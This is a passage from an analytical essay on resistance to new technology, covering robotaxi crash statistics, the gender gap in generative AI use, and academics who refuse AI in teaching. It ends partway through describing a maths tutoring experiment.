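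Some of the advantage is unrelated to driving skill, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh's team warned that beating it does not make a car "safe". Streetsblog USA makes the same complaint in the headline of *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about one fatal crash, so the absence of any in the IIHS data proves little.

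*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports the argument that a fall in total deaths might be unacceptable if more cyclists died. The IIHS sample had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to judge. Waymo's larger dataset partly answers the objection, with 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars are safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. It also weakens RAND's assumption that a large improvement needs widespread release, because Waymo had already cut crashes by around two-thirds when it had about 700 cars in early 2025. The case for selling cars that are only 10% safer therefore looks weaker than it did in 2017, though expanding a service with Waymo's record looks more justified.

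A neurosurgeon made that second case in the *New York Times*, calling driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and comparing them to a drug so effective that doctors stop the trial early. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the article read as if Waymo had paid for it (Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*). The comparison with a drug trial is too generous, since nobody randomly assigned trips to driverless cars or human drivers. But an 80% gap is hard to explain by differences in streets and passengers alone.

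### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. General Motors stopped paying for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

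The cost-of-delay argument was no help in judging Cruise, because the company did not publish enough information on its mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a human driver would have reported, but could not calculate a crash rate. Someone in San Francisco who opposed robotaxis in 2023 was therefore objecting to two companies, only one of which has since produced good figures.

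Kalra had feared that a single bad crash could halt the whole industry. Uber had also closed a programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The backlash against Cruise stopped that company, but Waymo carried on, and most of its driverless miles date from after 2023. This makes an industry-wide freeze look less likely than it did in 2017, at least where regulators can tell one operator from another.

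### How people describe cities that resist

Waymo still could not operate commercially in New York in 2026. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blamed the taxi lobby in the headline and wrote that the reason "is not technical, it is political". Unions and taxi owners did oppose the service, and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis in the rest of the state. But there is also a technical question. Waymo acknowledges on its safety page that the cities where it operates get no appreciable snow, so its crash figures don't show how the cars would perform in a New York snowstorm.

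Other accounts attribute opposition to fear. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a driverless car, and says that such fears have led to a backlash. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the IIHS result a milestone "for earning public trust". Both treat the public's attitude as the problem to solve, much as Rogers's colleagues treated farmers who would not listen.

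Academic work can also show pro-innovation bias. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analysed comments that Californians sent to the state regulator about paid robotaxi rides. It calls the fear of unemployment legitimate, but it recommends better handling of emergency vehicles partly to "reduce resistance", when that improvement would be worth making even if nobody had complained.

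In September 2026 four Minneapolis city councillors proposed that every driverless car carry a licensed driver as a safety monitor, paid at least the minimum wage. Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban", according to *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026). The description is fair, since a robotaxi that needs a paid driver loses much of its commercial advantage. The councillors' reasons included safety, traffic, public transport and the livelihoods of thousands of drivers, and crash rates are relevant to only some of these.

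### What crash rates do not answer

Jobs are the clearest example. Drivers' unions told a hearing in Massachusetts about both the economic and the safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*). In Atlanta, a union says robotaxis are already lowering its members' pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*), a complaint that would stand even if the cars were perfectly safe.

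A council can still use crash figures to estimate how many more injury crashes would result from protecting those jobs. If robotaxis drove 10 million miles a year in a city and matched Waymo's average safety record, keeping them out would mean about 31 more injury crashes a year, two of them serious. This assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile someone would have driven. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride adds traffic without preventing any injuries. Councillors may decide that the drivers' incomes justify the additional crashes, but they should know the estimate before deciding.

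Crash figures miss the harm driverless cars can cause by blocking emergency crews. If a car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death does not appear in any comparison with human drivers. In July 2026 the federal road safety regulator said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews (Moon (2026), *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Waymo cars had also blocked streets in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights, and the company had to suspend its service. Nobody has published a rate for such delays, so the harm they cause may turn out to be small compared with the harm prevented by avoiding crashes. A safety monitor might do little to improve Waymo's driving but could move a stuck car out of the way.

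Several governments have responded without banning the cars. Texas now requires operators to have licences and emergency plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California will fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

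Accountability also includes who decides. Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reports that the city's council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities choose whether and how driverless cars operate. A city could seek that power and still allow Waymo.

Bailey and Erickson (2019) wrote in *Selling AI* that promoters' constant use of the lives-saved argument had largely silenced discussion of other ways to make roads safer. Waymo replies that a society can pursue both driverless cars and other safety measures, and that private investors pay for its cars. This is reasonable, but the benefit of driverless cars shrinks if lower speed limits or better roads make human driving safer in the meantime.

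### When the argument is sound

The harm caused by delay is a good argument for adoption when someone has measured the benefit. RAND's 2017 estimates rested on assumed improvements, so a city that waited then was not ignoring any known saving of lives. By 2026, a city that waited was ignoring a known saving, at least if its streets and weather resembled those of Phoenix or Los Angeles. The evidence covers one company's cars, so another operator would have to supply its own.

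It also matters whether people can undo a mistake. California could take Cruise's cars off the road within weeks, whereas a mother whose milk had dried up could not easily go back to breastfeeding. Withdrawing permits does not bring back anyone who has died, and it may not bring back drivers who have left the trade. The problem is harder for a developer deciding whether to release an AI model for anyone to copy.

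Errors also need to stay small. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at once, as happened on a small scale during the San Francisco power cut. Planting uniform maize seed carried the same risk before the blight of 1970. Waymo's fleet had grown from 700 cars to about 4,000 by September 2026. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

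The researchers mostly propose reporting requirements. Every operator would report its monthly miles in each place, whether anyone was supervising the car, and any damage and injuries, in the terms that police already use. A city could ask for the same information, along with a record of every blocked fire engine, before letting in its first hundred cars.

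## The gender gap in generative AI use

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request, such as the chatbot ChatGPT. Men use it more than women do in most places researchers have studied. People who never use a chatbot don't have to explain why, whereas a city that keeps out driverless cars usually does, so researchers often supply the reason themselves. The reason they choose depends partly on their model of why people use technology.

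### The technology acceptance model

Much of this research builds on Fred Davis's studies of office software in the 1980s. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) proposed that two beliefs matter most in whether people use a program. Perceived usefulness is how much they think it would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how free of effort they think it would be. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with current use and 0.85 with expected future use, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59.

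The same year Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw tested a full model built on these beliefs, the technology acceptance model:

intention = a × attitude + b × usefulness

attitude = c × usefulness + d × ease of use

*Intention* is how strongly a person plans to use the program, and *attitude* is how they feel about using it. Researchers use questionnaires to estimate the weights *a* to *d*, which show how much each belief matters. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions after 14 weeks. What people thought others expected of them had no effect. The paper's stated purpose was to help managers with the problem of "underutilized computer technology", so it took for granted that unused software was a problem.

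In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh, Davis and two colleagues merged this model with seven others into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). It predicts people's intention to use a system from expected performance, expected effort and social influence, meaning whether people who matter to the user think they should use the system. A fourth factor, the help and equipment available, affects use directly. Expected performance mattered more for men, while effort and social influence mattered more for women.

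Acceptance models improve on Rogers's adoption curve in one respect, because they include people who reject a technology. In these models, someone who finds a program useless will not plan to use it, and the equations do not imply that this is a fault.

Usefulness in these models means usefulness to the user. Suppose two employees both think a chatbot would speed up their work, find it easy to use and have a manager who wants them to use it. One refuses because she believes its makers trained it on stolen books. Both models give the two employees the same score, so her refusal becomes unexplained error. The social influence measure would capture her colleagues' disapproval of the chatbot but not her own. Her objection might lower her attitude score, but the model that includes attitude explains it entirely by usefulness and ease of use.

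Researchers can add a variable for harm to others if they think of it. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), Yu, Talwalkar and two colleagues used interviews rather than a fixed list of factors. They spoke to 16 people who worked in journalism, law, medicine and the public sector, or who studied those who did. One of the four factors they identified was how people expected AI to affect others, such as patients or defendants.

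### How large is the gap?

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies of about 143,000 people and found the gap almost everywhere. TIME reported on a version of the review with 16 studies, in 15 of which women were less likely than men to use generative AI. The exception was a survey of technology workers in a handful of countries, in which slightly more women than men used it at work more than once a week.

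Unequal access does not fully explain the gap. Women were still less likely to use generative AI when researchers offered both men and women the chance. *New research reveals "staggering" gender gap in ChatGPT adoption* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of workers in Denmark that found a large gap even between men and women in the same occupation with similar tasks.

Ethier (2026), in *Harvard Research*, reports an update of the review with 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Among some 319,000 people, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI. The update's figure for the gap is 22%, because men were 22% more likely than women to be users. Equivalently, women were 18% less likely than men, and the difference was 8.5 percentage points. The relative gap has narrowed over time but has stayed at around 16% since early 2025.

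In the United States, the gender gap in the share of people who have used generative AI has almost closed. *Gen AI gender gap* (2024), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports a survey in which 50% of men and 37% of women had used generative AI. By February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women had used chatbots, according to International Business Times' *Women Use AI Chatbots Nearly As Often As Men* (2026). Those figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which chance alone could produce a difference of about three points. But Park (2026), in *The Gender Gap in AI*, Pew's own account, adds that men use chatbots more often and that women are more sceptical about what AI will do to their lives.

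### Training as the remedy

Writers on the gap mostly describe it as a loss. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* reports the review team's estimate that a lasting 25% gap could cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars in productivity. One essay on the subject is titled *Are Women Missing Out on AI*.

The gap is a reasonable concern because, if AI makes people better at their jobs, those who use it may earn more and be promoted sooner. Otis and colleagues add that developers train AI partly on data from its users, so systems that few women use may serve women badly, giving them less reason to use AI.

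The usual explanation for the gap is that women lack skill or confidence. Coursera, which sells courses in generative AI skills, argues in its *Gender Gap in GenAI Report 2026* (2026) that institutions must give everyone the skills to use generative AI tools. Surveys in several countries have found that women rate their knowledge of AI lower than men rate theirs and more often say they need training.

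However, a low rating of one's own knowledge may reflect modesty as much as ignorance, and training does not address some of the other obstacles. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, point out that housework and caring leave women less time to learn new tools. They add that others judge women less competent for using AI. A woman who expects that reaction may be making a shrewd career decision when she avoids the tool.

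*Are Women Missing Out on AI* describes a Norwegian study in which bans on AI in education produced large gender gaps in AI use, and warns that this could harm women's future earnings. If the gaps arose because women obeyed the bans and men did not, it would be odd to attribute them to women's lack of skill.

### Worry about AI in Britain

Stephany and Duszynski (2026) suggest in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* that women use generative AI less partly because they take its harms to society more seriously, and that this may be reasonable.

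The study used a British government survey of attitudes to data and AI, with 4,225 adults in 2023 and 4,947 different adults in 2024. It counted people as frequent users if they used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week, which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women did. Each person's worry score was the share of four possible AI risks they named (to mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs), so someone who named two scored 0.5. The mean score was about 0.2, so the typical respondent named one risk or none.

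The gap between men and women was wider among people who named each of these risks. The paper's appendix gives slightly different totals from its main text, but it has the fullest figures:

| Respondents in 2024 | Number of people | Women using AI weekly | Men using AI weekly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,927 | 14.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 |
| Saw a risk to mental health | 490 | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 |
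| Saw a risk to data privacy | 1,205 | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 |
| Saw a risk to the climate | 426 | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 |
| Saw a risk to jobs | 1,864 | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 |

The wide gender gap among people who worried about mental health is closer to evidence against the theory than for it. Women with this worry used AI about as much as women in general, while men with it used AI far more than other men. Perhaps heavy users see the effects on themselves or their friends, or young men are more likely both to worry and to use AI. Women who worried about the climate also used AI more than other women. Only women who worried about privacy or jobs used it less, by about three points.

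Stephany and Duszynski found the largest gender gap, nearly 46 points, among people who saw a risk to mental health and rated their understanding of AI highly. They examined every pair of characteristics shared by at least 50 people, and the largest of many results from small groups is likely to be exaggerated. Among people who worried about both mental health and jobs, the gap was only 6 points.

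The researchers also used random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions. They built separate forests for women and men in three age groups to predict who used AI frequently. Among adults up to 35, the worry score was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. Between 36 and 50 it came first for both sexes, and above 50 it came first for women and second for men. But the forests predicted poorly: given one frequent user and one other person, they identified the frequent user 61 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The rankings also show only that worry helps predict use, not whether worried people use AI less.

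Finally, the researchers matched people from 2023 with people from 2024 of the same sex and similar age, education and occupation, and compared their use where the 2024 person understood AI better or was more optimistic about its effect on society. These are the results for adults aged 18 to 35:

| Difference in the 2024 person | Women using AI | Men using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Understands AI better | 18% → 31% | 19% → 46% |
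| More optimistic about AI | 14% → 34% | 22% → 38% |

Better understanding of AI was associated with a bigger rise in use among men, so training alone might widen the gap. Optimism was associated with a rise of 20 points among women and 16 among men. The researchers stress that only the women's rise was statistically significant, but the four-point difference is small and could easily be chance. The method also cannot show which came first, since people may become optimistic about AI because they have started using it.

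Stephany and Duszynski acknowledge that their results do not establish causes and that they rely on self-reported data from one country at an early stage of adoption. They still argue that if people who care more about harm use AI less, unsolved harms keep them from its benefits, and the gap is partly a failure of governance. They recommend stronger privacy protection, more openness about AI's effects on the environment and jobs, and action against bias and misinformation. They explicitly reject men's level of use as the standard women should meet.

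This shifts the blame from individuals to the system, which is a fairer starting point than assuming that women need courses. The proposed reforms would be worth making even if they did not change how many women use AI. But the survey did not ask people who avoided AI whether worry was the reason. The researchers inferred that from the figures, as others had inferred a lack of confidence, and the mental health figures fit the inference badly.

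### What non-users say

Other surveys have asked people directly why they don't use AI. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian speakers, of whom 373 had not used a chatbot in the past year. Of these, 151 (40.5%) did not know about chatbots or how to use them. The other 222 (59.5%) preferred not to use them or saw no use for them. The abstract mentions the 40% who lacked knowledge or skill but not the larger group who had decided against chatbots.

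About 70% of the first group said that help with understanding and using chatbots might lead them to start, so a course could well suit them. Nearly a third of the second group said they had no interest in ever using one, compared with 13% of the first. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability.

The 59.5% figure probably doesn't hold for Italy as a whole. Respondents volunteered online, and 69% of them were graduates, compared with about 15% of the population, so the survey probably missed many people who lacked the skills. Some of those who saw no use for chatbots may also never have learned what chatbots can do. Earlier research on people who don't use the internet had the same problem.

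In the same survey, 87% of men and 75% of women used chatbots. Savoldi and colleagues report that women had 60% lower odds of using them, after adjusting for age, education, income and region. Odds are the number of users divided by the number of non-users, so they exaggerate differences when most people are users. Reading "60% lower odds" as "60% less likely" would greatly overstate the gap between women and men.

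Scientists gave more elaborate reasons. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, surveyed 868 researchers who write computer programs, almost all in the United States. They asked those who had never used AI for programming, or had tried it and given up, to explain why in their own words, and received 210 answers:

| Reason (an answer could contain several) | Answers |
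|---|---|
| Wanted to develop their own skills | 45 |
| Ethical concerns | 45 |
| Did not need it | 42 |
| Found that it saved no time | 41 |
| Found it inaccurate | 40 |
| Unfamiliar with the tools | 19 |

The ethical objections were mostly to AI's environmental impact and to the conduct of AI companies, including their use of copyrighted work. Only 19 answers, or 9%, mentioned unfamiliarity, which training would address. These respondents also volunteered, so the survey is better evidence of the range of reasons than of how common each one is. Coding tools have improved greatly since O'Brien and colleagues ran the survey in the summer of 2025, so scientists who gave up because of bugs have reason to try again, though better tools do not resolve objections to how companies obtained the training data.

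O'Brien and colleagues also give a reason to doubt people's reports of usefulness. Among scientists who used AI, those who felt most productive tended to be less experienced and to test and review their code less. The best single predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of AI-written code a person usually accepted at once. These scientists may have gained the most from AI, or they may have missed the most mistakes, but either would count as high perceived usefulness in an acceptance model.

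The concerns that non-users report may not be what stopped them from using AI, because users may have the same concerns. *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026) gave the same list of barriers to 359 designers who used AI and 84 who did not. Ethical concerns were equally common in both groups (23%), and doubts about accuracy were only slightly more common among non-users (37% compared with 33%). The one clear difference was that 40.5% of non-users thought AI was not useful enough, compared with 16.4% of users.

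This supports Davis's view that usefulness matters most, and it suggests that many people use AI despite ethical doubts. But the sample included only 84 non-users, nearly half of the sample came from Iran, and the list did not measure how strongly people felt, so the result does not rule out ethics as a deciding factor. Ethics does decide whether some people use AI, including teachers who have organised to refuse generative AI.

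### Does knowing more about AI lead people to use it?

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. They used data from several countries and six further studies. Training makes sense as a way to raise adoption only if the opposite is true and people want AI more once they understand it.

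People who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require a human being, but they did not rate it as more capable or more ethical. The link weakened for tasks that did not seem to need human qualities.

This seems to contradict the British and Italian surveys, in which people who felt they understood AI used it more. But those surveys relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, and using a chatbot every day probably makes people feel knowledgeable. Willingness to use AI is also different from using it. A student who has never tried AI may be eager to have it write an essay, while an engineer may use it daily without any awe.

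Tully, Longoni and Appel suggested that companies may benefit from marketing AI to people who know little about it, and that explaining how it works could reduce its appeal. This marketing advice follows from their results, but if people want a product less once they understand it, the seller's interest in adoption may conflict with the customer's interest in choosing well. A training course that left people better informed but less keen to use AI would count as a failure if judged by adoption.

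### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for one kind of non-use that they consider a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced it in *Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err* (2015).

In their five experiments, people forecast outcomes such as how well applicants would do on a business degree. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a person make them (or made them themselves), some saw both and some saw neither. Then they chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen it make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

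The design of the experiment justifies calling it an error to choose the human forecaster. Everyone wanted an accurate forecast, and the experimenters knew which forecaster was better. A person who chose the human gave up money, got nothing in return that the experiment could measure, and affected nobody else.

The inference fails when nobody knows how accurate the system is. A tool that is right 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of making a mistake in its first five tries, while one that is right 70% of the time has an 83% chance. So someone who sees an early mistake from an unfamiliar chatbot has good reason to suspect that it is the less accurate kind. The American clinics that doubted early breast-screening software were in this position, and later studies supported their doubts. Yu and Talwalkar note that researchers have also documented the opposite error, in which people accept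 flawed advice from AI.

It also fails when accuracy is not the only goal. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees described courts that use computer-generated scores of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness about such a prediction but cannot cross-examine a score. A lawyer who prefers the witness may be protecting the client's right to challenge the evidence, and that reason would still apply if the score were more accurate.

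Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Rogers would have called such adjustment re-invention. The finding suggests that some avoidance comes from how designers present a system rather than from a fixed dislike of machines.

One of the scientists who avoid AI had wasted hours on a bug because ChatGPT invented a command. Someone who has refused to test any newer tool since such an episode may be making the mistake that Dietvorst and his colleagues described. Avoiding AI in order to learn to program, another reason the scientists gave, is not that mistake, however accurate the tool becomes.

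## Teachers who refuse generative AI

Many teachers refuse generative AI because they think students who get essays from a chatbot do not learn to write. These teachers have published their reasons and collected signatures, so researchers have little need to guess at their motives. Even so, several studies treat the reasons as obstacles to adoption, using a theory that marketing scholars devised to help companies sell new products.

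### Innovation resistance theory

Rogers complained that diffusion researchers neglected rejection. In 1979 Jagdish Sheth, a marketing scholar, and W. H. Stellner called resistance the "less developed concept" in the field. TheorizeIt, an online directory of theories, traces innovation resistance theory to their paper and to a 1987 model by S. Ram. Ram and Sheth (1989), in *Consumer Resistance to Innovations*, then sorted the causes of resistance into five barriers. Three are functional and two are psychological:

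- *usage* (functional): the product clashes with people's habits or ways of working;
- *value* (functional): its performance does not justify its cost;
- *risk* (functional): people fear physical, financial or social harm, or doubt that the product will work;
- *tradition* (psychological): it conflicts with customs and norms;
- *image* (psychological): it would change how people see themselves or how others see them.

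Under the theory, non-adopters at least have reasons, some of which concern the product. A mother in a village without clean water who refused infant formula would have scored high on the risk barrier. But the word "barrier" implies that she should have got past it. Ram and Sheth wanted to explain why customers resist innovations "even though they are considered necessary and desirable". They advised companies to find the causes of resistance and develop a marketing strategy "to attack them". That could mean making the product safer, which would be a fair answer to the mother. But the theory can't be used to conclude that she was right and that the company should stop selling formula in her village.

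### A questionnaire for Estonian lecturers

*Comparing Resistance Across Two Digital Technologies* (Brennecke, Frank and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five barriers to both generative AI and distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies. *To accept or not to accept* (Kalmus and Nikiforova, 2024) adapts them for university teachers, because most earlier studies had asked what makes students accept ChatGPT and hardly any had asked why lecturers hold back. It keeps the five barriers, adds one for the lecturer's institution and one for outside pressures, and provides 31 statements for lecturers to rate from 1 to 5.

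| Barrier | Statements | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 4 | AI creates a need for new teaching methods |
| Image | 3 | Colleagues criticise me if I allow AI |
| Risk | 6 | AI harms problem solving and critical thinking |
| Usage | 5 | AI makes it harder to measure what students learn |
| Value | 4 | Students gain little from AI in my courses |
| Organisation | 5 | My institution does not support me in allowing AI |
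| Environment | 4 | Government policy does not support students' use of AI |

The first of their eight hypotheses was that more than half of educators prohibit generative AI in their courses. Each of the other seven was that a particular barrier increases resistance. They proposed to test these with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates how strongly groups of answers are associated with an outcome.

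The six statements in the risk barrier are that students can rely on AI too much, lose problem-solving and critical thinking skills, pass with less effort, endanger their academic integrity, receive misleading information and have trouble checking it. Kalmus and Nikiforova also mention biased output when they explain why they expect resistance, but none of the statements covers it. The six statements are claims about how AI affects students, and researchers could test most of them on students. The questionnaire measures only how strongly lecturers agree with them, and the model uses that agreement to predict resistance. It can show that lecturers who think AI weakens critical thinking are more likely to resist it, whether or not AI has that effect.

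Some of the other statements do not clearly measure resistance. An enthusiast could agree that AI creates a need for new teaching methods, which counts towards the tradition barrier. A lecturer whose reputation among students suffers when she forbids AI has a reason to allow it, but her answer adds to the image barrier. The environment barrier counts both a lack of government support for AI and an institution's expectation that lecturers allow it. Kalmus and Nikiforova plausibly reason that pressure to adopt can provoke resistance, but lecturers in opposite situations could get the same score.

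The results in *Generative AI Adoption in Higher Education* (Kalmus and Nikiforova, 2024) are more favourable to the resisters than the questionnaire is. Estonian educators had largely embraced generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the first hypothesis. Those who resisted mainly doubted its educational value or found it hard to adapt their assessments. Kalmus and Nikiforova concluded that resisters thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits and were not merely averse to technology, but they still recommended AI literacy and institutional support. Support would help a lecturer who has to redesign an exam, but not one who has correctly judged that AI adds nothing to her course.

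### Other surveys of reluctant staff

For *Opting Out of AI*, Shata (2025) surveyed 294 academics in the social sciences and humanities at two American universities. A third of them did not use generative AI. Some lacked time or knowledge, and some saw no benefit. Others felt that using it would compromise their professional identity, feared for human creativity, or objected to harms such as the treatment of the workers who filter content for ChatGPT. One wrote, "I object to it on a moral and creative basis". Shata classed the theme containing this answer as a psychological barrier, which treats a moral argument as a fact about the person making it.

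Non-users were more worried about AI than users in Shata's study, as Shata had expected, but the paper reports the opposite. It gives average concern scores of 1.94 for users and 1.77 for non-users and treats the higher score as more worry. The published percentages reproduce both averages to two decimal places when a major concern counts as 1 and no concern as 4, so a lower score means more worry. For example, 72.7% of non-users called AI's lack of originality a major concern, compared with 43.1% of users. Shata attributes non-users' reluctance largely to discomfort with new technology, which did predict whether they intended to start using AI. Their concerns narrowly missed statistical significance as a predictor (p = 0.056, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), so these concerns deserve more weight than Shata gives them.

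*Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (Yang, Öge and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 staff at a British university, who each picked their three main barriers from a list of eleven. Academics outside science and technology mostly chose ethical and cultural barriers, while scientists and administrative staff more often chose rules, governance and equipment. The researchers concluded that universities needed to do more than offer general training, which avoids blaming individuals. But they classed "Uncertainty about AI's effectiveness in improving learning outcomes" as an individual barrier, alongside lack of training and lack of time, and included no option for lecturers who were certain that AI made learning worse.

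Advice to managers can be blunter. In *Use the five stages of grief to guide academic staff*, Mehmet and Khusainova (2026) adapt a scheme that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross developed for people facing death. They grant that resistance is partly about teaching. But the last stage is acceptance, so under this scheme a lecturer who never accepts AI can only be stuck at an earlier stage. Rogers's adoption curve has the same limitation.

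### The refusers' own reasons

American writing teachers organised early. In November 2024, Sano-Franchini, Fernandes and McIntyre (2024), in *Refusing Generative AI in Writing Studies*, announced a guide with ten premises in support of refusal. Hult (2025), in *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*, circulated a definition of refusal to a mailing list. It covers the many ways in which people consciously choose not to use generative AI, where they are able to, and so excludes lecturers who have not got round to trying it.

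In 2026 the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of American college writing teachers, passed a resolution on generative AI. The preamble criticises technology companies' use of the education sector (CCCC, 2026). The resolution says that no teacher or student in a writing class should have to "sign up for, prompt, or otherwise use generative AI" (quoted in *The Trouble with Refusal Rights*, 2026).

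In June 2025, academics in the Netherlands wrote *Open Letter* (2025) to their universities. The Dutch version, *Open brief* (2025), has 1,650 signatures. The academics asked universities to keep AI out of their software, ban it for student assignments as they ban essay mills, stop promoting it, protect academic freedom and keep critical discussion free of industry money. They compared AI companies to the tobacco and oil industries and wrote that "reasoned resistance must always be an option".

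Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and other signatories expanded on this in a position paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez and colleagues, 2025). They complained that universities did not consider rejecting AI "a valid position". The later published version also contested the idea that all students cheat or that all of them need AI. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest argues that students who learn through automation will be unable to solve problems when something breaks. Her colleague Iris van Rooij adds that the AI industry funds much of the academic research on AI. Rogers had made a similar point about change agencies.

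An international letter, *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), followed in July 2025. Its 1,467 signatories promised not to use generative AI to mark work or design courses, and not to rewrite the curriculum to teach "AI literacy". They objected to the piracy of creators' work, exploitative labour and environmental damage, and saw too little evidence that students learn more with AI. The American Association of University Professors, a union and professional body, has a copy on its website. Furze (2025), in *The Right to Resist*, defended the signatories against critics who thought they wanted to ban AI.

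A coalition of more than 260 organisations and experts asks for a delay instead. *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools* proposes keeping generative AI products away from schoolchildren for five years while regulators write safeguards and parents and teachers learn about the effects. The petition does not specify what result would end the pause early or extend it.

### Replies to the refusers

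The most common reply to teachers who refuse AI is that students will need it at work. Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* warns that resistance alone may not prepare them and urges teachers to guide students in using AI critically. A graduate who has never used a tool her colleagues rely on may indeed be at a disadvantage. The article also calls resistance "neither realistic nor sustainable" because nearly all students already use AI and companies are investing trillions of dollars. The investment shows that companies expect large returns, and wide use shows that students find AI convenient, but neither shows that students learn from it. By the same reasoning, a hospital in Chile in 1968 could have defended formula because most mothers already used it.

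Others compare the refusers to earlier pessimists. Times Higher Education's *Invoking AI's harm to critical thinking is a weak defence for universities* lists the printing press, the photocopier, the calculator and the internet as tools that academics might have resisted. All four succeeded, so the list has the same flaw as diffusion research that studied only innovations that spread.

*Against the “Against”* (2025), written with ChatGPT's help, argues that AI can speed up learning and make it more equal when used properly, and objects that Guest and colleagues do not distinguish critical from uncritical use. That objection is a fair criticism of the Dutch letter, which asks for a ban on AI in assignments however students use it.

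Giving students a right to refuse AI also poses a practical difficulty. *Another CCCC, Another Rejection of AI* (2026), by a writing teacher who builds AI into assignments, predicts chaos if students can opt out of it in any course. A teacher who refuses AI in a compulsory course also makes the decision for students who may have wanted to use it, much as a city that keeps out driverless cars decides for its residents.

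Saunders argues in *Why Higher Education's AI Backlash Reveals Some of Its Deepest Cracks* that if the refusers were mainly concerned with teaching, they would experiment with AI and assess the results instead of banning it outright. He cites a January 2026 survey in which 95% of American academics worried that AI would make students too reliant on it. Such wide agreement doesn't show that the worry is correct, but researchers have begun to test it.

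### What students learned in trials

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They assigned nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school to practise maths in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbook. Some also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The rest had a tutor based on the same model, with safeguards. It was instructed to give hints instead of answers, and teachers had given it the correct solutions and common mistakes. Afterwards all the pupils took an exam without AI.

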